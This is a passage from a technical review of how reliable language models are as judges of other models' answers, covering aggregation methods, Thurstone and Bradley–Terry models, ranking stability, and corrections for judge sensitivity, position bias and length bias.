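*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about reliability. In its experiments, judges had to assess only how well an answer followed instructions, but some answers had been made more assertive, longer or more flattering. These changes reversed judges' choices between two answers more often than they changed the outcome when judges scored each answer separately. When two answers were designed to be equal in quality, judges often gave them the same score but still picked a winner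 when comparing them side by side.

These findings are compatible, since seeing two answers together probably makes any difference more noticeable, whether it matters or not. This helps a judge when one answer is clearly better but misleads it when the two are about equally good, as the answers of leading models often are. The Language Model Council catches some of these cases by counting a verdict as a tie if it reverses when the answers swap places, but a judge that prefers the longer answer will prefer it in both orders.

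Scores are also the only format that can show whether an answer is good, since a model can win every comparison in a weak group and still give poor answers. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on students' mathematical solutions, needs scores because a student's mark should depend on the solution and not on how the rest of the class did.

In practice the formats overlap. The judges in Agents-as-Peers saw all the answers to a question together and were told to use at least three different scores if the quality varied, so their marks were partly comparisons.

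Margalit and colleagues also converted the marks into about 254,000 pairwise results, 35% of them ties, and calculated Elo ratings from those. The resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.755 with the ranking by average score, even though both came from the same marks. Some of the difference comes from the version of Elo they used, which updates the ratings after every comparison and so depends on the order of the comparisons. Still, switching to Elo changed the ranking much more than correcting for severity did.

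Full rankings raise the same issue of how to combine them. Suppose three judges rank three answers A, B, C and two judges rank them B, C, A. A Borda count with 2, 1 and 0 points gives A 6 points, B 7 and C 2, so B wins. But a majority of the judges prefer A to both B and C.

The Kemeny–Young method picks the order that contradicts the judges least often. The order A, B, C contradicts them four times, because two judges put both B and C above A. The order B, A, C contradicts them five times. No other order has fewer than four contradictions, so A wins.

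*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods. Six models from the GPT-4o and Claude families ranked all six anonymous answers to each question, including their own. The questions came from existing tests and from GPT-4. Gao and colleagues then compared the ranking for each question with the models' order on Chatbot Arena.

On Gao and colleagues' general question set, Kemeny–Young gave a median correlation of 0.571, against 0.371 for the best single judge on that measure. The mean correlations were much closer, at 0.367 and 0.313. Gao and colleagues also describe the combined rankings as more stable, but on this set the correlations for Kemeny–Young varied slightly more from question to question than those for any single judge. Combining the judges seems to have helped on a typical question without preventing bad results on others.

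### What the rankings have been compared with

Most of the evidence for peer evaluation comes from comparisons with tests that have right answers. AutoBench's ranking correlated at 0.78 with MMLU-Pro when all twelve models judged and at 0.61 when gpt-oss-20b judged alone. For GPQA, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. Loi and colleagues conclude that a panel works better than a single judge.

Twelve models are too few to establish this. A correlation of 0.78 among twelve models has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.94. The result also depends heavily on gpt-oss-20b and Mistral Small 3.1, which are far ahead of the others on MMLU-Pro and came first and second in AutoBench. Without them, the correlation in the published scores falls to about 0.6.

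Guo and colleagues' mathematics ranking correlated at 0.74 with MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and their programming ranking correlated at 0.93 with LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Margalit and colleagues also found that the marks models gave each other tracked their accuracy on two tests with known answers.

These results show that panels can often recognise correct answers. They are weaker evidence that panels can judge condolence letters or policy memos, where a judge must weigh qualities that no answer key covers. Models that are good at one task also tend to be good at many others, so a ranking by general ability will resemble most other rankings, whatever the judges paid attention to.

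Even a close match with Chatbot Arena, whose voters choose between answers to all kinds of questions, is not good evidence that a panel of models has measured open-ended quality, because tests with fixed answers can match it almost as closely. In *Decentralized Arena*, Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models judge pairs of one another's answers to questions from existing datasets. For 15 models, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.957 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.952 for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. For 66 models, the correlations were 0.974 for the panel's ranking, 0.897 for MMLU-Pro and 0.965 for MixEval, another test with fixed answers. MixEval may do so well because its questions resemble what real users ask.

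Gao and colleagues' result for creative writing has the same weakness. Across all the writing tasks, their combined ranking correlated at 0.914 with Chatbot Arena, but the match was weak and variable on individual tasks. No person judged the pieces the six models wrote, so it is impossible to tell whether the panel was wrong on those tasks or a lower-ranked model had written the better piece.

A direct test needs people to judge the same kind of answers as the models did. The researcher who audited Agents-as-Peers ran such a test on 540 answers and found a modest correlation of 0.520 between the human and peer marks. The correlation would probably have been higher if the answers had varied more in quality. The human marks also came from only one person, and some of the answers were factual.

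The Language Model Council provides the best evidence on open-ended answers. Its designers recruited 102 people to compare advice from nine of the models, and the Council's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.92. A few models judging alone did about as well, including DBRX Instruct at 0.917, but they separated far fewer pairs of models. The study covers only one task, and two people gave the same verdict on a comparison only 51.9% of the time, when choosing at random between two answers would give about 50%.

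## Why noisy judgements can still give stable ratings

People in the Language Model Council's study agreed with each other 51.9% of the time. If they all had the same chance of picking the better answer and made errors independently, each would have picked it about 60% of the time. One such verdict is very weak evidence, but a few hundred together can rank two models correctly almost every time.

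### Thurstone's law

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), worked out how to turn inconsistent verdicts into measurements. Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting several times won't always prefer the same one. Thurstone supposed that the perceived quality of each sample varies around a typical value, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that the observer picks whichever looks better at the time. The verdict changes less often when the samples differ more in quality, so the share of verdicts a sample wins shows how much better or worse it is than the other.

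The law is

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

where S₁ and S₂ are the typical values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the amounts by which perceived quality varies, and r is the correlation between the two variations within a comparison. The number x₁₂ converts the first sample's share of wins into standard deviations on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70% and 2.33 for 99%. In the simplest case the variations are equal and uncorrelated, and the gap is √2 · x₁₂ · σ. A sample that wins 70% of the time is then 0.74σ ahead.

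The Bradley–Terry formula works the same way but uses a slightly different curve. Both make testable predictions. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C about 85% of the time.

Some inconsistency in a judge's verdicts is useful because it helps estimate the distances between samples. A perfectly consistent judge would give only their order, because a 100% win rate fits any large gap.

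Thurstone meant the law mainly for one observer who judges each pair many times. He thought it would also work for a group, as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the samples.

### Five premises

The argument for trusting ratings built from fallible verdicts needs five premises:

1. Quality lies on one scale, so each model has a single strength and only the difference between two strengths affects who wins.
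2. The judge does better than chance, preferring the better model's answers more than half the time.
3. The judge's errors do not depend on who wrote the answer.
4. The errors are largely independent, so they cancel out as verdicts accumulate.
5. The questions are a fair sample of whatever the rating claims to measure.

If all five premises hold, the ratings get closer to the truth as the number of comparisons grows. Judges that favour their own answers violate the third premise, judges that make the same mistakes violate the fourth, and questions written by the contestants put the fifth in doubt.

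Ratings can be stable even when some of the premises are false. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will produce nearly the same ranking every time someone repeats the test, but that ranking is not a valid ranking of quality.

### Noise and bias

Suppose A deserves to beat B 70% of the time, but the judge flips a quarter of the verdicts at random. A then wins

$$0.70 \times 0.75 + 0.30 \times 0.25 = 0.60$$

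of the comparisons. A is still ahead, but the Elo gap falls from about 147 points to 70. In general, flipping a fraction f of the verdicts multiplies A's lead over 50% by 1 − 2f. Random flips therefore shrink the lead but can't reverse it unless the judge flips more than half of the verdicts.

The smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. If A's true win rate against B under this judge is p, the number needed to put it 1.96 standard errors above 50% is

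$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

This gives about 20 comparisons for a 70% win rate and 92 for 60%. In either case, A would finish ahead in about 97% of repeated tests. So the noise more than quadruples the number of comparisons needed, which matters much less when the judge is a program than a person.

Now suppose the judge also likes B's style, and in a quarter of the comparisons it picks B for that reason alone. A wins 60% of the remaining three-quarters, which is 45% overall. The chance that A finishes ahead now falls as the test gets larger:

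| Comparisons | Random flips only (A wins 60%) | Random flips and a preference for B's style (A wins 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81% | 33% |
| 100 | 98% | 16% |
| 400 | Over 99.9% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for A's win rate would run from about 42% to 48%. This interval is narrow, but it excludes the correct win rate of 70%.

Even a much milder fault can make confidence intervals misleading. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated judges that favoured no model and differed only in how sharply they distinguished good answers from bad ones. They then calculated ratings with the standard Bradley–Terry formula, which treats all judges alike. The 95% intervals contained the true rating less than 95% of the time, and even less often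 as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals shrank while the estimates stayed slightly wrong.

### Do the verdicts fit on one scale?

If quality lies on one scale, a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, the three verdicts form a cycle and are called non-transitive. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles.

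*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles in judgements of how well models follow instructions. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on about 4% of instructions when the three models being compared were far apart, and on 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21–23% however far apart the models were, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

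Cycle rates for other judges and tasks mostly fall in the same range. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers, cycles made up 4.7% of the cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

These cycles do not refute the first premise, because noise alone can produce them. Suppose three models lie on a single scale, where A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 85% of the time. A judge that follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly will still produce a cycle in about 15% of such triples. Cycles would be stronger evidence against a single scale if the same ones recurred.

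Judges' verdicts mostly don't form cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts only triples in which the judge picked the same winner of every pair in both presentation orders. At most 1.7% of these triples were cycles, and four of the eight settings had none. Some samples were small, though, and finding no cycles in 117 triples is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%. Xu, Ruis and colleagues also found no cycles between models once they averaged the verdicts over all instructions.

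*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three small open models compared homeless households by their need for housing, and emergency patients by urgency. If the cases lay at equal intervals on one scale, the share of triples that form cycles should fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the number of cases. The share stayed constant, but this is little evidence about the first premise, because the study varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets from a fixed pool. A random subset has the same expected share of cycles as the whole pool, however the judge behaves.

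They also found that a judge can contradict itself often and still give a repeatable ranking. Qwen gave the most repeatable rankings on all four datasets, even though it had the most cycles on three of them and Llama had the fewest on all four. This can happen because a judge might repeat the same contradictory verdicts every time. Nor does a low rate of cycles guarantee a stable ranking, because a judge might pick a new order at random for each run and follow it perfectly within that run.

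The first premise is less likely to hold when quality has several parts. Suppose three judges read three policy memos. The one who cares most about rigour ranks them A, B, C, the one who cares most about clarity ranks them B, C, A, and the one who cares most about originality ranks them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

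*Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows that real measurements can conflict in this way without any judge. It treats measures of a model's performance, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, as voters, and finds a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. That figure exaggerates how common the problem is, because a subject counts if any three measures give a cycle among any three models. Running time is also much less closely related to accuracy than a memo's clarity is to its rigour. Still, a single rating for memos has to weigh rigour against clarity, and a different weighting could give a different order.

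### Pairs too close to call

A judge's accuracy depends on how much the answers it compares differ in quality. When two answers are equally good, no judge can do better than chance, and Thurstone's law predicts that its verdict will vary from one reading to the next. Failing to recognise a much better answer is a more serious fault.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that the usual measures of a judge's reliability don't separate errors on pairs of answers close in quality from errors on pairs far apart. Errors on close pairs tend to cancel out because they go in both directions, while errors on distant pairs nearly always lower the better answer's rating. They simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs but differed in which pairs they got wrong. The rankings got much worse as the errors moved from close pairs to distant ones.

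They then had six small models judge 200 school reading texts, which teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays. On the reading texts, Gemma-3-4B picked the same winner in both orders for only 22% of pairs, and for only 9% of the closest quarter of pairs. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 78% of pairs, yet its ranking was barely closer to the teachers' (a correlation of 0.69, against 0.68 for Gemma). GPT-5.4-mini was about as consistent as GPT-5.4-nano, but its correlation was 0.83.

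Across the twelve combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the most distant pairs correlated strongly with the accuracy of the ranking (0.90). The correlation for consistency on all pairs was 0.56, which was not statistically significant with so few data points.

This helps to tell strong models from weak ones. It helps less at the top of a ranking, where most pairs are close, and Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges and models improve. The texts in their experiment also varied a lot in quality, as school essays do.

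The second premise does not hold for some judges. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, each with a human vote. The answers came from nine models, and the human votes showed a statistically significant winner for 23 pairs of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of those pairs. GPT-6 Luna reached a significant result for only 14 pairs and agreed with the voters on seven of them, which is no better than chance.

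More verdicts would probably not have helped. In those 22 cases, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the voters' choice with only 25 verdicts per pair of models, often fewer than the voters needed. Luna failed to do so for 16 of the 23 pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

Luna's verdicts were fairly consistent too. When Han and Kim had it judge about 500 of the answer pairs three times each, it gave the same verdict every time for 81% of them. So someone without human votes could easily have missed the problem. The problem may also be specific to their set-up, since they ran Luna with its reasoning turned off. The votes expressed preferences, and there might have been good reasons for Luna's verdicts to differ from them, but then the votes and the verdicts were measuring different things.

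### Five kinds of stability

A claim that a ranking is stable can mean at least five things, depending on what changes:

| What changes | Does the usual confidence interval cover it? |
|---|---|
| The sample of verdicts, redrawn at random from those already collected | Yes |
| The run, with the same procedure carried out again | Partly |
| The judge | No |
| The contestants | No |
| The questions | Only for more questions of the same kind, and only if whole questions are resampled |

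Published confidence intervals usually come from the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the collected verdicts and recalculates the ratings for each one. The variation between the results shows how much the ratings depend on chance in the data, but every sample comes from the same judges and contestants.

A ranking can pass this test and still depend on very few verdicts. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 human votes, removing two was enough. In both of those votes, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked below fortieth, and such upsets count heavily in the Bradley–Terry formula. When a language model judged answers from Chatbot Arena, removing nine of 49,938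 verdicts changed the top model. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) also reports that changes to under 1% of the comparisons substantially affected the top places in seven datasets.

These results are less alarming than they sound. A random sample is unlikely to leave out exactly the two votes that matter, and if dropping two of 57,477 votes can swap first and second place, the two models were practically tied. Huang and colleagues found that models with closer ratings were easier to swap. The results mainly show that the model in first place may be barely ahead of the one in second.

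The stability of a ranking also depends on the benchmark's design. MT-Bench uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 verdicts (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions and the judges' expertise may explain this stability.

Rerunning the test is a stricter check if the models write new questions and answers. The rankings in The Token Games changed little between runs, but the leader in League of LLMs often changed. The usual interval covers the judge's random inconsistency, which adds to the spread of the verdicts. It doesn't cover anything that affects a whole run, such as an unusual batch of questions.

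Repeating only the judging is a weak check. Flash-Lite gave identical verdicts in all three of Han and Kim's repeats, which shows that it is predictable and would repeat any mistakes.

Changing the judge had the largest effect in these experiments. Nine models form 36 pairs. The rankings from Haiku and Flash-Lite each differed from the human votes on the order of two pairs, those from Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each differed on six, and the one from Luna differed on 15. A random ranking would differ on about 18. Han and Kim had predicted before the experiment that rankings would remain stable when the judge changed, but they report that the results did not support this.

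Changing some of the contestants can alter the order of the others, although if the first premise held exactly, only random error could cause this. Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a single opponent, and the order depended on which opponent they chose. When they instead compared every pair of models and combined the results with the Bradley–Terry formula, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.950 to 0.964. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in rankings by average win rate, a developer can push a model up by entering many slightly weaker ones for it to beat.

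Changing the mix of questions can reverse a ranking even if every verdict is correct. Suppose A beats B on 70% of legal questions and 40% of creative ones. With equal numbers of each, A wins 55% of the time. If only a fifth of the questions are legal, A wins 46% and B ranks higher. A confidence interval based on the first set of questions doesn't account for this change, however many questions the set contains.

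### Essays ranked by comparison

Schools and exam boards have tested Thurstone's method for years under the name "comparative judgement". Teachers look at two essays at a time and choose the better one, instead of marking each out of 20, and software uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the choices into scores.

Researchers usually report a statistic called scale separation reliability,

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

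where SD² is the variance of the scores and MSE is the average squared standard error. It estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences between essays. If the scores have a variance of 2.5 and the average squared error is 0.5, SSR is 0.8. If all the essays were equally good, the spread would be nothing but error, and SSR should be close to 0.

A more direct check is to split the judges into two groups at random, calculate scores from each group's judgements and see how well they agree. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reports both measures for 101 sets of human comparisons, about three-quarters of them from education. The median SSR was 0.91, and the median correlation between the two groups' scores was 0.79. Much of the difference arises because each group provides only half the data. A standard correction for this, which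 Kinnear and colleagues note does not strictly apply here, raises 0.79 to about 0.88.

Reliable ratings need only a modest number of comparisons. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) found that each piece of work needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Each comparison involves two pieces, so 40 essays need about 200 to 280 comparisons to reach 0.70, out of 780 possible pairs.

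These figures are encouraging for open-ended questions, since an essay has no answer key either. But teachers who mark the same exam share training and a fairly clear idea of a good essay. Kinnear and colleagues found SSR below 0.8 for cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza, despite more than 100 comparisons for each sample, probably because people have different tastes in food. Judgements of condolence letters may fall somewhere between those of essays and food.

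The highest reliability figures came from adaptive comparative judgement, in which software uses the results so far to pair essays of similar quality. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays this way and reported a reliability of 0.97 in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*.

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed that adaptive pairing can inflate the statistic so much that even random verdicts give an SSR above 0.8. This can happen, for example, when all the essays are equally good but some win their first few comparisons by chance. The software then pairs winners with winners and losers with losers, which leaves few comparisons to test whether the gap between the groups is real. The scores spread out, which increases SD² and therefore SSR.

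Real essays show the same effect. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, ran an adaptive study of English exam essays and found a reliability of 0.97. When judges compared every pair in a subset of the essays, the reliability fell to a little over 0.8. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of only about 0.7, yet its scores matched examiners' marks slightly better, so the adaptive study's higher reliability had brought no gain in validity.

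According to *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, SSR may also be too high when the judges on a panel work to different underlying standards, a situation Thurstone warned about.

Language-model contests can run into the same problem if they use adaptive pairing to save comparisons. Xu, Ruis and colleagues propose a version of the Swiss system used in chess, where players meet opponents with similar results. In a field of 20 models, it would cut the number of opponents a new model faces from 19 to 5. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that Swiss tournaments, like other adaptive schemes, can greatly exaggerate differences in strength and make the results look more reliable than they are. The ranking may be less affected, since the shorter tournament run by Xu, Ruis and colleagues agreed with Chatbot Arena nearly as well as a full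 one did.

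## Correcting for judges of unequal skill and known habits

The standard Bradley–Terry formula gives every judge's verdict the same weight. If some judges can barely tell good answers from bad ones, their verdicts pull all the ratings closer together. Several recent methods instead estimate each judge's skill from the same verdicts they use to rate the models.

### Estimating a judge's sensitivity

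The simplest extension multiplies the gap between two models' ratings by a number that belongs to the judge:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \text{ according to judge } k) = \sigma(\gamma_k(\theta_i - \theta_j))$$

Here θ_i and θ_j are the ratings of models i and j, and γ_k is judge k's sensitivity. If model i's rating is 1 higher than model j's, a judge with a sensitivity of 2 prefers model i 88% of the time, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.1 prefers it 52% of the time, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0 chooses at random.

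Estimating γ does not require any correct answers. Suppose three judges compare models A, B and C many times:

| Judge | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The first two judges fit the formula almost perfectly, with a gap of 1.39 between neighbouring models. Judge 3's verdicts form a cycle, since its first two columns imply that A is well above C and its third implies the opposite. A sensitivity of 0 fits these verdicts best whatever the ratings are, so Judge 3's estimated sensitivity is 0 and it has no influence on the ratings. If the formula treated all three judges alike, the gap would fall to about 0.74.

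Sensitivity measures how well a judge's verdicts fit the estimated ratings, not whether the verdicts are correct. A judge that always ranked the models C, B, A would also have a sensitivity near 0, because it contradicts the other two judges. Reversing all the ratings and the sign of every γ would leave the predictions unchanged. The methods below mostly avoid this ambiguity by requiring γ to be positive or to have a positive average, which assumes that the judges as a group prefer better answers.

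### What the weighting gains

Xu, Tan and colleagues published a judge-aware framework in January 2026 that uses this formula. They assume that the judges' errors are independent once the ratings and sensitivities are known, that every judge could be shown any pair of models, and that the models are not all equally good. They prove that, under these assumptions, only one set of ratings and sensitivities fits the true verdict probabilities, apart from the choice of zero point and scale. They also prove that the estimates approach the true values as comparisons accumulate, and that the estimation errors become approximately normal, which makes valid confidence intervals possible.

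The method was tested on MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena, UltraFeedback (a large collection of model answers with preference ratings) and a new dataset with 45 models and 18 judges. On Chatbot Arena, weighting ten judges by sensitivity raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. The weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but its lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003, with a margin of error of about 0.21 on each rating.

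Some of the other gains are less convincing. With six weak judges and two strong ones, weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference came from the same weighted method, fitted to all the data. On Chatbot Arena, weighting narrowed the confidence intervals by 5%, but it also shrank the range of the ratings by about a third, so the intervals were wider relative to that range.

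*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a similar model called BT-σ. It uses the probability that a judge assigns to each choice instead of only the choice, so it works only with judges whose probabilities are available. It first averages each judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers. It then divides the gap between two ratings by σ_k, a separate number for each judge, so 1/σ_k has the same role as γ_k.

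BT-σ assumes that all the judges respond to the same underlying ratings and differ only in how sharply they do so. Qian and colleagues support it with experiments instead of a proof that it recovers the true parameters. Eight small open models judged news summaries from SummEval and replies in conversations from Topical-Chat, two datasets with human scores. The table gives the average rank correlation with those scores:

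| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the judges' probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry, all judges equal | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 | 0.598 |

Most of the gain over averaging comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, and weighting the judges adds about 0.01. On SummEval, the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 without weighting. BT-σ may therefore be most useful when nobody knows which judge is best, because it does about as well as that judge.

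The estimated weights also correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. On SummEval, 1/σ_k had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely a judge's verdicts formed cycles, and 0.72 with how well the judge agreed with people. Both figures are rough because there were only eight judges.

### Judges with different standards

A single sensitivity cannot describe a judge that uses different criteria from the rest of the panel. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three answers to a coding question. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert prefers A to B 62% of the time, but two general-purpose judges prefer A only 15% of the time. If all three judge equally often, A wins 31% of its comparisons with B, and plain Bradley–Terry ranks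 the buggy answer first.

Their model, published in May 2026, adds a term for this kind of disagreement. In its simplest form, the chance that judge k prefers i to j is

$$\sigma\big(\gamma_k(\theta_i - \theta_j) + u_k(v_i - v_j)\big)$$

where v_i and v_j measure some feature of the answers, such as polish, and u_k is how much more or less judge k cares about it than the average judge does. The method estimates these numbers from the verdicts, so nobody has to name the feature in advance.

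Yu and colleagues separate agreement from disagreement by defining the consensus ratings as the average of the judges' own ratings. They assume that a few features unrelated to the consensus explain the remaining disagreement. They also assume that each judge's comparisons connect all the models, at least indirectly. They prove that these assumptions leave only one way to split the verdicts into consensus, sensitivity and disagreement, apart from the sign of each feature. The confidence intervals become accurate as the same panel gives more verdicts, even if the panel is small.

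Yu and colleagues reused the four datasets from the January study and predicted verdicts that they had left out of the fit. Their model was 1 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the one with sensitivities alone. On Chatbot Arena, it predicted 65% of the verdicts correctly, against 58% for both the sensitivity-only model and plain Bradley–Terry. These results are good evidence that judges differ in their standards as well as their skill, but weaker evidence that the rankings are better, since a method can predict a judge's verdicts accurately even when the judge is wrong.

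They also simulated a panel in which six judges were reliable only on mathematics and three only on coding. The new model recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs, the sensitivity model in 35, and plain Bradley–Terry in none. But in the coding example, the consensus still ranks the buggy answer first. The model's output shows that one judge disagrees, but someone else has to work out that this judge is the expert.

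### When a position habit looks like poor judgement

One judge in the January study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, had an estimated sensitivity of only 0.046, which suggests nearly random verdicts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, found that when this judge saw the same two answers in both orders, it picked whichever answer came first more than 99% of the time. Among the eight judges whose sensitivities the January study listed, the ranking by sensitivity was almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by preference for one position (rank correlation −0.98).

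Showing each pair of answers in both orders prevents a judge's habit of picking the first one from favouring either model, but the judge can still look much less sensitive to differences in quality than it is. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. If one answer is better by 0.5 and the judge's true sensitivity is 1, the better answer wins about 94% of the time when it comes first and 15% when it comes second. The average is 55%, whereas the same judge without the habit would prefer the better answer 62% of the time.

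Liu and colleagues show that for answers close in quality, ignoring position multiplies the estimated sensitivity by about

$$1 - D^2$$

where D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equal answers than the second. In the example, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the estimate falls to 36% of its true value. They checked the formula on 15 judges, using separate questions to estimate the position habits and the sensitivities. The predicted and observed reductions matched very closely, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale.

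Their method, OSCAR, estimates the habit along with everything else:

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k(\theta_a - \theta_b) + \beta_k + \lambda_k L + \phi_k F\big)$$

The first answer comes from model a and the second from model b. The number β_k is the judge's preference for the first position. L compares the lengths of the two answers, and λ_k is the judge's preference about length. F records whether either answer comes from the judge's own model family, and φ_k is the judge's preference about family. The final ratings describe what a judge would prefer without these habits. Statisticians have added order effects to models of paired comparisons since 1977, according to *DIAL* (2026), a related method that also uses a small number of human comparisons.

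Adding the position term alone reduced the error in predicting left-out verdicts by 14–23% on the four datasets. Much of this gain probably comes from predicting which position a judge will choose, which is not evidence about the models. On human votes from MT-Bench, the error fell by only about 1.5%. Still, the corrected ranking of the six models matched the ranking from people's votes exactly, while the uncorrected ranking swapped GPT-4 and Claude-v1 at the top.

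The correction also changed which judges looked worst. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20 judges by sensitivity. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's estimated sensitivity was zero even after the correction in the calculations for the 15-judge test, and Liu and colleagues left it out of the comparison. When a judge nearly always picks the first answer, for whatever reason, its choices give almost no information about quality.

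Judges vary a lot in how much they favor one answer position over the other. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this for 21 judges on MT-Bench. One position won about 69% of the time with Qwen 3 8B, 58% with GPT-5.4 and 50.4% with Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash strongly favored one position but gave highly repeatable verdicts.

The habit also depends on the task and the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a slight position preference in Norman and colleagues' test, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs of news summaries, and whichever came first in both orders for only one pair. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, judges usually favoured the summary next to the original article, so moving the article from the start of the prompt to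 the end could reverse their preference. An estimate of β from one prompt may therefore be wrong for another. Letting judges call two summaries equal and having them reflect before choosing together reduced conflicts between their verdicts in the two orders by 44–65%.

### Length and style

Judges' length preferences are harder to measure, partly because longer answers are sometimes better. When four judges compared summaries of unrestricted length in the same experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. After a program made the models rewrite their summaries to about 10% of the article's length, the longer summary won 57%.

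Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested AI judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and similar markup. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (always preferring the markup), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and GPT-4o 0.10. Two people preferred the formatted version in 57% of a sample of 30 pairs, against 73–97% for four of the five judges. The judges differed more on length, with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro favouring longer versions and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favouring shorter ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts for any of their 21 judges, so a correction that suits one judge and task may be wrong for another.

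Length control estimates how much a judge's verdicts depend on length and then calculates what the results would be if the answers were equally long. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that this can be impossible from comparisons alone. Suppose a long answer beats a short one 73% of the time. The long answer may be better by 1, or the two may be equally good and the judge may have a length preference worth 1. More generally, if x_i is the length of answer i and c is the judge's preference for length, the changes

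$$\theta_i \to \theta_i + \delta x_i, \qquad c \to c - \delta$$

leave every predicted verdict the same for any δ. Extra comparisons do not help. Xu, Zeng and colleagues increased their number 26-fold and still learned nothing about c. Position is different because a tester can show the same two answers in both orders.

A method that still estimates c relies on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. Xu, Zeng and colleagues made them unrelated in one test by adding empty elaboration to randomly chosen answers. The correction then raised the share of the best answers that five inexpensive judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points, while most of the leading models found them all without it. On SummEval, where people tended to give longer summaries higher scores, the correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

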